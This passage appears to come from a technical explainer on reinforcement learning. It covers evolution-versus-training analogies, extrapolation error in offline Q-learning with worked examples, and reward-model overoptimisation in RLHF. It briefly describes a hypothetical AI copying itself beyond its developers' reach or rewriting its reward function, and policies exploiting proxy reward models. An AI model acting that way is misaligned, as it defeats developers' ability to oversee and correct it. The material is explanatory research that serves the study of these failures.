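An outer search can also keep the learning rule fixed and choose the starting weights. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent and then scored it. The best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights from before training, with random noise added. As in most animals, offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned. The search therefore favoured starting weights that led to high scores after a short period of training.

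On pole balancing, ordinary evolution and ordinary gradient descent both kept the pole up for the maximum of 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the network kept it up for about 5 steps without further training, no better than the roughly 7 steps of an untrained network. Yet across thousands of possible positions, it agreed with the successful networks on whether to push left or right more often than chance would explain.

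The benefit appeared in a second task, in which networks learned the attributes of various plants and animals from correct answers instead of rewards. Over 4,000 generations of selection, the networks' error before training stayed flat or got worse, but the number of passes through the data that they needed to learn the task fell from 1,597 to 148. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, called the evidence incomplete and were unsure how far the method differed from earlier ones. The speedup also comes from supervised learning, so it is only indirect evidence about learners that depend on reward.

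### Which process resembles AI training

If evolution builds learners, we can compare the training of an AI system either with evolution or with learning in a single brain. Pope argues for the second comparison in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). Soares treats our ancestors' world as the training environment and the modern world as deployment. Pope objects that nobody alive today trained in the ancestral world. Every brain starts afresh and learns from its own rewards and sensory errors, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. We should therefore expect them to behave differently, and the difference is little evidence of what one trained system will do when its inputs change.

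Pope also thinks that the ratio of inner to outer steps is very different in evolution and AI training. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates (the inner steps) in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one outer step. Before culture, nearly everything a brain learned was lost at death. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do, which is how Pope explains the leap in human ability. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of inner steps for every outer one and then deleting the result, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

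Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, agrees in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He compares the genome to the code a programmer writes, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult to the trained system. In this comparison, evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings in the code. But he thinks much of Soares's warning still applies. He imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. Ev gave them a learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, tested them in Africa, and left. Ev returns today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Humans still have the drives Ev installed, but they have built surroundings in which those drives lead to behaviour Ev did not foresee.

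This is a good answer to the point about separate training runs. Modern people do learn afresh, but they learn from an old reward function that now operates in new conditions. The agents that opened boxes are a small example. If the food had never appeared, they could still have learned about their actual world, and accurate values would have led them to keep opening empty boxes, because their reward function rewarded opening boxes.

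Pope and Byrnes disagree more sharply about how an AI might advance. Pope expects a system's abilities to broaden only as its training data does. Byrnes replies that progress requires someone to pick out good ideas and build on them, as well as pass knowledge on. People can do this partly by noticing whether an idea makes sense, without new data, as mathematicians did for centuries before computers could check proofs. An AI that did the same would keep gaining options its training had never covered. Pope expects alignment methods to largely carry over to more capable systems. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, although he grants that developers can watch and correct their systems, which Ev could not do while away for 100,000 years.

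### Planning with learned values

Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* why even a correct reward function might not control a system that combines an actor, a critic and planning. The system has to judge a plan before carrying it out, when there is no reward yet, so it uses its learned value function. TD learning keeps that function close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can diverge in unfamiliar ones, which a system that invents new plans will often encounter. State N is a small example, because values learned in M make action A look good there. Kosoy's planner, by contrast, would score plans with the reward function itself.

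Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though it would trigger the brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction even take naltrexone, which blocks the rewarding effect of opioids, and so in a sense edit their own reward function. But refusal alone doesn't show that a person's values have diverged from reward. If a drug gives a reward of 10 today and −1 each day for the next month, its return is about −20, and a person with a perfectly accurate value function would also refuse it. Evidence of divergence would be a person who refused the drug even though taking it would bring more reward over a lifetime.

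The argument doesn't depend on that case. Normally, once a plan is complete, the reward corrects the values for next time. Byrnes is concerned about plans after which this correction would come too late, such as the system copying itself out of its developers' reach or rewriting its reward function.

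## Q-learning from fixed data: values for actions nobody tried

Because Q-learning can use records of another policy's behaviour, it looks well suited to tasks where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous. A hospital may have years of treatment records, but it can't let a program try out treatments on patients. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely on a fixed dataset. The learner doesn't act during training, so it can't find out what an unrecorded action would have done.

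Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) showed in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that standard value-learning methods can fail badly when they learn from fixed data. They attribute this to *extrapolation error*, in which the learner assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs it has not seen. The error arises during bootstrapping, when an update uses the value of a next action that is rare or missing in the data.

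### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose that state M in the two-step task gains a third action, C, which gives a reward of −2 and ends the episode. The data come from the policy that chose between the original actions at random, so they contain no examples of C, but a network trained on them still gives C a value. For example, suppose the actions in M are pushes on a lever, with a force of 0 for B, 3 for A and 5 for C. In the data, B gives a reward of 0 and A gives a reward of 3. A network that extends the straight line through these two points gives C a value of 5 instead of −2.

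Q-learning's target for Right is the highest value in M, which is now 5 instead of 3. Training therefore ends with these values:

| Action | In the data | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right | yes | 5 | 3 |
| A | yes | 3 | 3 |
| B | yes | 0 | 0 |
| C | no | 5 | −2 |

The policy that picks the highest-valued action goes Right and then C. Its predicted return is 5, but its actual return is −2, while the random policy that produced the data averaged 1.25. The value of Right is wrong even though the data contain plenty of examples of it. The TD errors don't reveal the mistake, because they are zero on every recorded transition.

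Trying C once would begin to correct the estimates. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a separate entry for each action, a reward of −2 moves C from 5 to 1.5, which is below A. The next two passes through Right lower Right's value from 5 to 4 and then to 3.5. A learner that collects its own data tries C because of its high estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates like this can even be useful, because they make the learner explore.

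The error can arise even when an agent collects fresh data. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) found it in such an agent after greatly enlarging the part of the value network's input that depends on the action. Sudden jumps in the estimated values coincided with large dips in reward. The researchers stabilised training by limiting each target to the range of values estimated for recorded actions. In the example, that limit would hold the target for Right at 3.

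### Three sources of the error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's definition also covers some errors about actions that do appear in the data. They name three causes:

- *Absent data* is the problem with C. The estimate depends on how the network happens to continue from similar examples, and it can be arbitrarily bad if there are none nearby.
- *Model bias* comes from having too few records of a chance event. Suppose an action D wins 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 2, for an average of −0.8. If the data contain one attempt and it won, Q-learning settles on 10.
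- *Training mismatch* arises because the loss counts every record equally, so the network fits best where the data are most plentiful. If a very simple network must give two states the same value, and 99 records show a value of 0 while one shows 10, the best fit is 0.1. That is a poor estimate for a policy that only visits the second state.

Giving more weight to the records that matter to the new policy can reduce the mismatch, but it cannot supply a record of C.

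### The bias of the maximum

Even if extrapolated values are too low as often as they are too high, Q-learning's target will be too high on average because it uses the highest estimate, as in the slot machine example. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent errors drawn from the standard normal distribution. The average estimate is 0 in expectation, but the expected value of the highest is about 1.54, rising to about 2.5 with 100 actions.

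Bootstrapping then carries the bias to earlier states, where the next maximum adds to it. If every state in a long task has ten such actions, the estimated value of a state is 1.54 plus γ times the estimated value of the next one, or 1.54 / (1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 that is 154, even though the task never gives any reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline learning as a harder version of this problem, because the action with the highest estimate may also be missing from the dataset.

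Double Q-learning helps less here than it does online, because neither of its two sets of estimates is based on any data about C. Two similar networks may well extrapolate along the same straight line and both give C a value of 5.

### When the error feeds itself

In a neural network, raising one value usually raises the values of similar inputs too. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting loop. An overestimate raises the values of earlier actions through bootstrapping, which in turn raises the overestimate, and the values may grow without limit.

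For example, let Right start at 3 and C at 5, and suppose that every increase of 1 in the value of Right raises C by k. No record of C holds it down. Right keeps moving towards C until the two are equal, at

x = 5 + k (x − 3), or x = (5 − 3k) / (1 − k)

With k = 0 both values end at 5, with k = 0.5 they end at 7, and with k = 0.9 they end at 23. If k is 1 or more, the two values never meet and both grow forever. The earlier example of two states with values w and 2w diverged for the same reason.

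This divergence requires the combination known as the *deadly triad*: bootstrapping, off-policy data (data from a different policy) and function approximation (computing values from shared parameters with a network or formula). Without bootstrapping, the learner would fit Right's value to the returns recorded after it, without using C's value. With data from its own policy, it would try C and receive −2. If it stored each value separately in a table, updating Right's value would not change C's, though C would keep its initial value.

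Each of these is hard to give up. The average return recorded after Right is only 1.5, so a learner that relied on recorded returns would not learn that Right can lead to 3. An offline learner cannot collect fresh data, and a table does not work when there are too many states to list.

### The reward that a Q-function implies

The Bellman equation computes values from rewards, but one can also solve it for the reward. Given any Q-function, define

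r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The given Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation for r_Q by construction. If γ is below 1, or every episode ends, the equation has only one solution, so Q is the optimal Q-function for r_Q. A learner with inaccurate values therefore behaves like a perfect planner with a different reward function.

In the example, the implied rewards for Left (1), Right (5 − 5 = 0), A (3) and B (0) are all correct. For C, which ends the episode, the implied reward is 5 instead of −2. This is the only mistake about reward, and the overestimate for Right follows correctly from it.

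This makes precise the claim that value learning can extrapolate reward wrongly. The average TD error for an action is r − r_Q, the actual reward minus the implied one. Training that removes the TD errors therefore makes the implied reward match the actual reward for every recorded action, but it does not require a match for C, which is not in the records. Even if the programmers wrote a perfect reward function, offline Q-learning would not apply it to C, because it uses only the recorded rewards.

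Fujimoto and colleagues proved a closely related result for tabular Q-learning. When trained on a fixed dataset, it converges to the best policy for an altered task. In that task, the outcomes of recorded actions occur as often as they do in the data, and every unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the table starts at 0, C's implied reward is 0 and the learner correctly chooses A. If it starts at 5, the learner chooses C.

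The error need not be about reward, however. If the learner has no model of what C does, a value of 5 could equally mean that C gives no reward and leads to a state worth 5. A Q-function doesn't distinguish between these two cases, and the whole error appears as reward in r_Q only because the formula for r_Q uses the true p. In a network, the implied reward for C may also keep changing during training as the values of other actions change.

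### Learning from another agent's experience

Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to test how much this matters. They trained it with DDPG, an actor-critic method in which the actor learns to produce the action the critic rates highest. In each test, a new DDPG agent learned only from data that another DDPG agent had collected.

| Dataset | Where the data came from | Return of the new agent | Its value estimates |
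|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | the whole training run of an agent with strong random noise in its actions, 1 million steps | far below the other agent's | highly unstable |
| Concurrent | an agent still in training, with both agents learning from its growing records | far below the other agent's in every trial | diverged |
| Imitation | a fully trained expert, 1 million steps | failed to learn | diverged rapidly |

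The concurrent test is the most informative. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same records at the same time, yet the agent that collected the data learned well and had very stable value estimates. The only important difference was whose policy chose the actions. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried that action and the result entered the shared records, whereas the other agent's mistakes did not affect what was recorded.

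The expert's data were no safer, because an expert rarely shows what happens after a bad action. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two states and two actions. The expert takes one action in the first state, for a reward of 1, and the other action in the second state to go back. A method that estimates values from similar records has only one example of each action, so it applies that example in both states. With γ = 0.99, it values the first action at 50.25 and the second at 49.75 in both states. It therefore always picks the first action and never returns to the first state to earn the reward again, even though it has correctly learned the value of everything the expert did.

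Poor data can be enough when they cover the task. DDPG learned two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour.

### Restricting actions: BCQ

The most direct remedy is to stop the policy from choosing unfamiliar actions. In the version for tables, the update takes the maximum only over actions recorded in the next state. In the example this leaves A and B, so the target for Right is 3. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if outcomes involve no chance and the data consist of whole episodes, the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state.

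With continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, requiring an exact match to the data is too strict. *Batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ) therefore trains a second network to generate actions like those in the data. It samples ten of these actions, uses a third network to adjust each one within a small range Φ, and picks the one with the highest value.

BCQ also keeps two value networks, and its target gives 75% of the weight to the lower estimate and 25% to the higher. If the estimates for one action are 5 and 1, its combined value is 2. An action with estimates of 3 and 2.8 has a combined value of 2.85, so it is preferred. Disagreement between the networks, which is more likely where data are scarce, therefore lowers an action's combined value.

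On all three datasets, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates stayed stable. It also did much better than a noisy expert whose actions were random 30% of the time, so it did more than copy. Plain imitation still worked best on the expert's own data.

BCQ can't discover a good action that nobody recorded. If C's true reward had been 5, BCQ would still have ignored it. Its success also depends on the network that generates the actions. When Fujimoto and colleagues widened Φ on the expert data, the values became less stable and performance fell.

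### Penalising unseen actions: CQL

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the values of those that the data don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared TD error. In a common version, the loss for each state is

α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions ] + ½ (TD error)²

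The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty lowers the highest values and raises those of recorded actions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the penalty mostly affects unseen actions because the TD error anchors the values of recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. In their experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

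The effect on M is easy to calculate if each action has its own table entry and A and B occur equally often in the data:

| α | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | stays at 5 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.68 | falls without limit |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.36 | falls without limit |

The penalty corrects the mistake about C, but it also distorts values that the data had already determined. As α grows, the values of A and B move closer together. The value of C can also keep falling without limit. *RankQ* (2026) identifies this unbounded pessimism as a weakness of CQL, because after long training the values can drop so steeply around the recorded actions that the actor receives gradients that are too large.

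CQL also depends on good data, because favouring recorded actions helps little when most of them are bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour on two simulated walking and running tasks, and found that CQL did worse as the random share increased.

### Avoiding the question: IQL

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) trains its value functions without using the value of any unrecorded action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, an average weighted towards the higher values. IQL fits V(s) to the values of recorded actions, multiplying the squared error by τ when an action's value is above V(s) and by 1 − τ when it is below.

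In M, where A is worth 3, B is worth 0 and both are equally common, the best fit satisfies τ (3 − V) = (1 − τ) V, so V = 3τ. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, 1.5. With τ = 0.9 it is 2.7, and with τ = 0.99 it is 2.97. As τ approaches 1, the value of Right approaches 3, and the calculation never uses C's value.

IQL learns Q and V separately so that lucky outcomes don't inflate a state's value. If it took the expectile of raw outcomes, an occasional win of 10 from action D would raise the value of the state, although D loses 0.8 on average. IQL first averages over the outcomes of each action to get Q, then takes an expectile of Q over the actions, which gives more weight to the better ones.

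The method can miss a good action that is rare in the data. If only 1% of the records in M show A, τ = 0.9 gives a value of 0.25, and even τ = 0.99 gives 1.5. Raising τ further makes the estimate depend on a few records. In tests reported in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ lowered IQL's total score by 16.2%.

IQL also needs a separate step to produce a policy. This step imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β (Q − V)). With β = 1, A gets about 20 times the weight of B, so the policy picks A about 95% of the time. This step also avoids C, since there is no recorded C to imitate.

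Gulcehre and colleagues also avoid unrecorded actions during training, by learning the values of the policy that produced the data and taking the maximum only when the agent acts. Right would then get its recorded average of 1.5, unaffected by C's value of 5. But the agent would still choose C on arriving in M, because C's wrong value is the highest there. To deal with such errors, Gulcehre and colleagues add a penalty that ranks actions from successful episodes above the others.

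### Whether value error is still the main obstacle

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about whether value learning is the main bottleneck in offline RL. Park, Frans and colleagues argued in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) that it often is not. In 15,488 training runs, they separately varied how much data the value function and the policy received. How a method turned values into a policy usually mattered more than how it learned the values. On one walking task, IQL's weighted imitation scored 99, while a policy that followed the slope of the same kind of value function, with a penalty for straying from the data, scored 191. The exception was a large maze with long journeys and sparse rewards, where value learning mattered more.

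They also found that policies often went wrong in unfamiliar states. When trained agents continued learning from fresh experience, their policies' accuracy often hardly changed on recorded states but improved on the states the agents themselves reached. This problem differs from the one with C because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the training updates evaluate unseen actions only in recorded states, whereas a policy in use can reach entirely new states.

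Much of the same team then found a value error that doesn't require unseen actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, 2025) trained standard methods on up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount, for four long robot tasks. They chose data with good coverage and removed goals that might require extrapolation. No standard method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at one, moving eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem.

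Park and colleagues traced part of the failure to bias that builds up over repeated bootstrapping. They built a task like a combination lock, in which each of up to 4,096 states has one correct action and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. The data covered every action. Learners that bootstrapped after every step had about the same TD errors as learners that bootstrapped every 64 steps, but their values were much further from the truth. If each update adds a bias of 0.01, the total over 4,096 steps is about 41 when bootstrapping after every step, but only 0.64 when bootstrapping every 64 steps, which takes 64 updates.

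Less frequent bootstrapping improved results on many of the robot tasks, and so did splitting the policy into one part that sets subgoals and another that reaches them, but no method mastered all four. Shorter horizons can discard necessary information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on short segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable even with unlimited data. In the two-step task, for example, immediate rewards alone make Left look better than Right.

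Several papers from 2026 still treat value error as a central problem. *SMAC* (2026) calls it the main problem offline methods try to overcome. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls value generalisation a fundamental bottleneck for agents that must reach many different goals. It found that several algorithms generalised excessively on a maze task, and that a different network design made the values much more accurate. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) notes that even for methods that stay close to the data, the theoretical upper limit on extrapolation error grows with 1 / (1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 loosens that limit by a factor of 100.

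Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a method's performance depends heavily on how it uses its learned values. They trained an actor only to imitate the data. When the agent acts, the actor proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one that a separately trained critic rates highest. With IQL's critic, this raised the average success rate on 30 simulated tasks from 47.9% to 68.5%. Even a critic trained by plain Q-learning worked well, and it beat standard IQL in most environments.

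In such a system, the critic can overrate C without much harm because the actor rarely proposes it. When Lin and colleagues instead trained actors to follow a critic, the actors chose actions further from the data. Between 17% and 31% of their actions fell outside the region that normally holds 95% of an imitator's actions, compared with 7% for a pure imitator. They also tested CQL's penalty on a task with two cubes. Actions stayed closest to the data at α = 2, but success peaked at α = 10 and fell with larger penalties.

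The idea resembles BCQ, and it hasn't always performed best. In the 2024 comparison, a method that picks the best of several imitated actions usually scored below the one that followed the slope of the values. Which works better probably depends on the task and on how well the imitation model captures the data.

Overall, the evidence suggests that value error is still a major obstacle, but that errors in the values of untried actions are only part of it. Existing methods can largely keep a policy away from such actions. They do less about errors that build up over long tasks, or about states the policy first meets in use. It is also hard in practice to tell which problem one has. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, in a case about automated bidding, that logs can't show which version of an offline policy is best without a live test.

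### Direct optimisation with fresh and old data

REINFORCE and evolution strategies avoid this error when they use fresh samples, because their updates use only returns that the current policy has collected. If REINFORCE starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C, it soon tries C, receives −2 and makes C less likely. An estimate of C's value never affects the update for Right. The policy network still extrapolates to new states, but its outputs there don't become training targets. Adding a critic can bring the problem back, as in language-model training when updates bootstrap from inaccurate values.

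The drawback of policy-gradient methods is that they constantly need new samples. They can reuse old ones through *importance sampling*, which multiplies each recorded return by the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy chose at random between the original actions, and the new one picks Right and A with probability 0.9 each.

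| Episode | Return | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Right, then A | 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| Right, then B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The weighted average return is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.25 × 3.24 × 3 = 2.53, which is what the new policy would earn. This estimate is unbiased and doesn't require a value function.

Its variance grows rapidly with the length of the episode, because the weights multiply. If the two policies differ by this much at each of 20 steps, an episode in which the old policy made all the new policy's preferred choices has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Only one in a million recorded episodes has this weight. The average squared weight is about 20,000, so it takes roughly that many old episodes to provide as much information as one new one. Fujimoto and colleagues add that the method needs the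 old policy's action probabilities, which a dataset may not include, and that it works poorly when actions have many dimensions.

Importance sampling doesn't solve the problem of C either, because the old policy never chose C and the weighted average leaves out whatever the new policy would earn there. A policy that always went Right and then C would have an estimated return of 0 instead of −2. In a task where every recorded return was negative, an optimiser could therefore raise its estimated return by moving probability towards actions that nobody had tried. PPO's clipping limits both problems when the samples come from nearly the same policy, but it helps little when the only data are another policy's old records.

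## Learned reward models under optimisation

A REINFORCE learner that tries action C soon stops choosing it, because the environment returns the true reward of −2. Suppose instead that the reward comes from a network that was trained only on A and B and scores C at 5 by extending the same straight line. A learner that tries C now receives 5, so it chooses C more often. The learner has no value function, so the error comes from the reward network. More experience doesn't correct it, because every new attempt at C earns the same wrong score.

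Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, they ask people to compare answers, train a reward model on the comparisons, and optimise the policy against that model.

### Fitting rewards to comparisons

A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

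P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₀)))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error is also harmless in use, because the ranking stays the same.

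Comparisons provide little information about answers unlike those that people compared. Suppose that the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², and that people have compared only answers of 50 and 150 words. They prefer the longer answer, which is in fact better, 88% of the time. A reward model that fits a straight line through the true quality at these two lengths gives a score of 2x + 0.75.

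| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 150 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 200 | 4 | 4.75 |
| 300 | 3 | 6.75 |
| 400 | 0 | 8.75 |

A policy that starts with answers of around 100 words and is optimised for the reward model's score will improve until its answers reach 200 words, then get steadily worse. Optimisation moves the policy outside the training data because the highest scores lie where nobody has compared answers.

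### The gold-model experiment

Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of many answers, which is expensive if people have to judge them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

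The experiments optimised against the proxy reward model in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampled n answers from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. The reinforcement learning (RL) runs used PPO to train the policy on the proxy's scores.

They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by the *KL divergence*, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it depends only on n. Let u be the share of the policy's ordinary answers that score below the chosen one. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of n, the density is n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. Therefore

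KL = E[ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) ] = log n + (n − 1) E[ log u ] = log n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 10, this is 2.303 − 0.9, or about 1.40 nats. The best of 1,000 is at 5.9 nats and the best of 60,000 is at 10. (If answers can tie, these figures are upper limits.)

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score rose and then fell along these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

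R is the gain in average gold score over the original policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at the peak, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βd. Past the peak, the gain shrinks and reaches zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance for RL.

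With the made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Reaching that peak takes about 150 answers. The best of 10 gains 0.83, and the best of 60,000 gains 0.66, so sampling far past the peak makes the selected answer worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

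Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. RL moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

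Results for individual questions vary widely around the averages. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy model gave its highest score, 0.23, to a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

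### Noise, extrapolation and wrong weights

Optimising an imperfect proxy need not make a policy worse. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy scores, on average, 1 point above average on gold. The policy's gold score then rises half as much as its proxy score, however hard one optimises. They therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers that lie outside the proxy's training data. In other experiments, they had also seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better, as in the length example.

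The same rise and fall can also occur without extrapolation. The post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric explanation. Suppose an assistant can divide up to one unit of effort between accuracy and friendliness. The true reward is 3 × accuracy + friendliness, but the proxy is accuracy + 3 × friendliness. With 0.1 of each, the true reward is 0.4. Climbing the proxy by the steepest route raises both until the effort runs out at 0.3 accuracy and 0.7 friendliness, where the true reward is 1.6. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to give up accuracy for friendliness, so the policy ends with no accuracy and a true reward of 1.

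This proxy had the wrong weights from the beginning. The mistake didn't show while there was spare effort, because both rewards could rise together. Developers therefore can't tell from the gold curve alone which kind of error they have, and the remedies differ. Comparisons of unusual answers would correct the error in the length example, but more comparisons made with the wrong weights would only confirm the second proxy.

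John Wentworth, commenting on the post, argued that the usual problem is generalisation rather than approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true reward everywhere, the option that scores highest on the proxy has a true reward within 2ε of the best possible, because the proxy can overrate that option by at most ε and underrate the true best by at most ε. Serious failures therefore require a proxy that is far from the true reward somewhere. One of his examples is the British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. A co-author of the work largely agreed. Two rewards often look close on the behaviour seen so far but are not close once the policy changes. In the effort example, the proxy's weights never change, yet the two rewards are equal at the starting point and differ by 2 once all the effort goes into friendliness.

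The rise and fall is not universal either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work from 2025 that found conditions under which each of four patterns occurs when a model picks among sampled answers: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

### Later measurements

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's RL curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation. Removing the separate reward model doesn't help either, since the policy still has to extrapolate from the same comparisons.

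The 2022 work gave no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit in a simplified model where the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

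where p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a new question. The second term has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the highest of m normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m). If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. The limit also suggests how far to optimise. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

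To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the very slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They found each peak using the gold score, which developers can't see. They also selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

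*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models as judges of creative writing. Each judge read two stories and picked the better one, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on readers' votes on Reddit, supplied the labels. Each policy then wrote pairs of new stories and was trained with DPO on the judge's choices.

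At every size, the judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained with the immediate-answer judges. Even among reasoning judges, a version saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the finished version, with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set doesn't measure a judge's errors on the stories the policy writes during training, and the policy's quality depends on those errors. Judge size was a more reliable guide to policy quality than accuracy was. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best immediate-answer judge had 14 billion.

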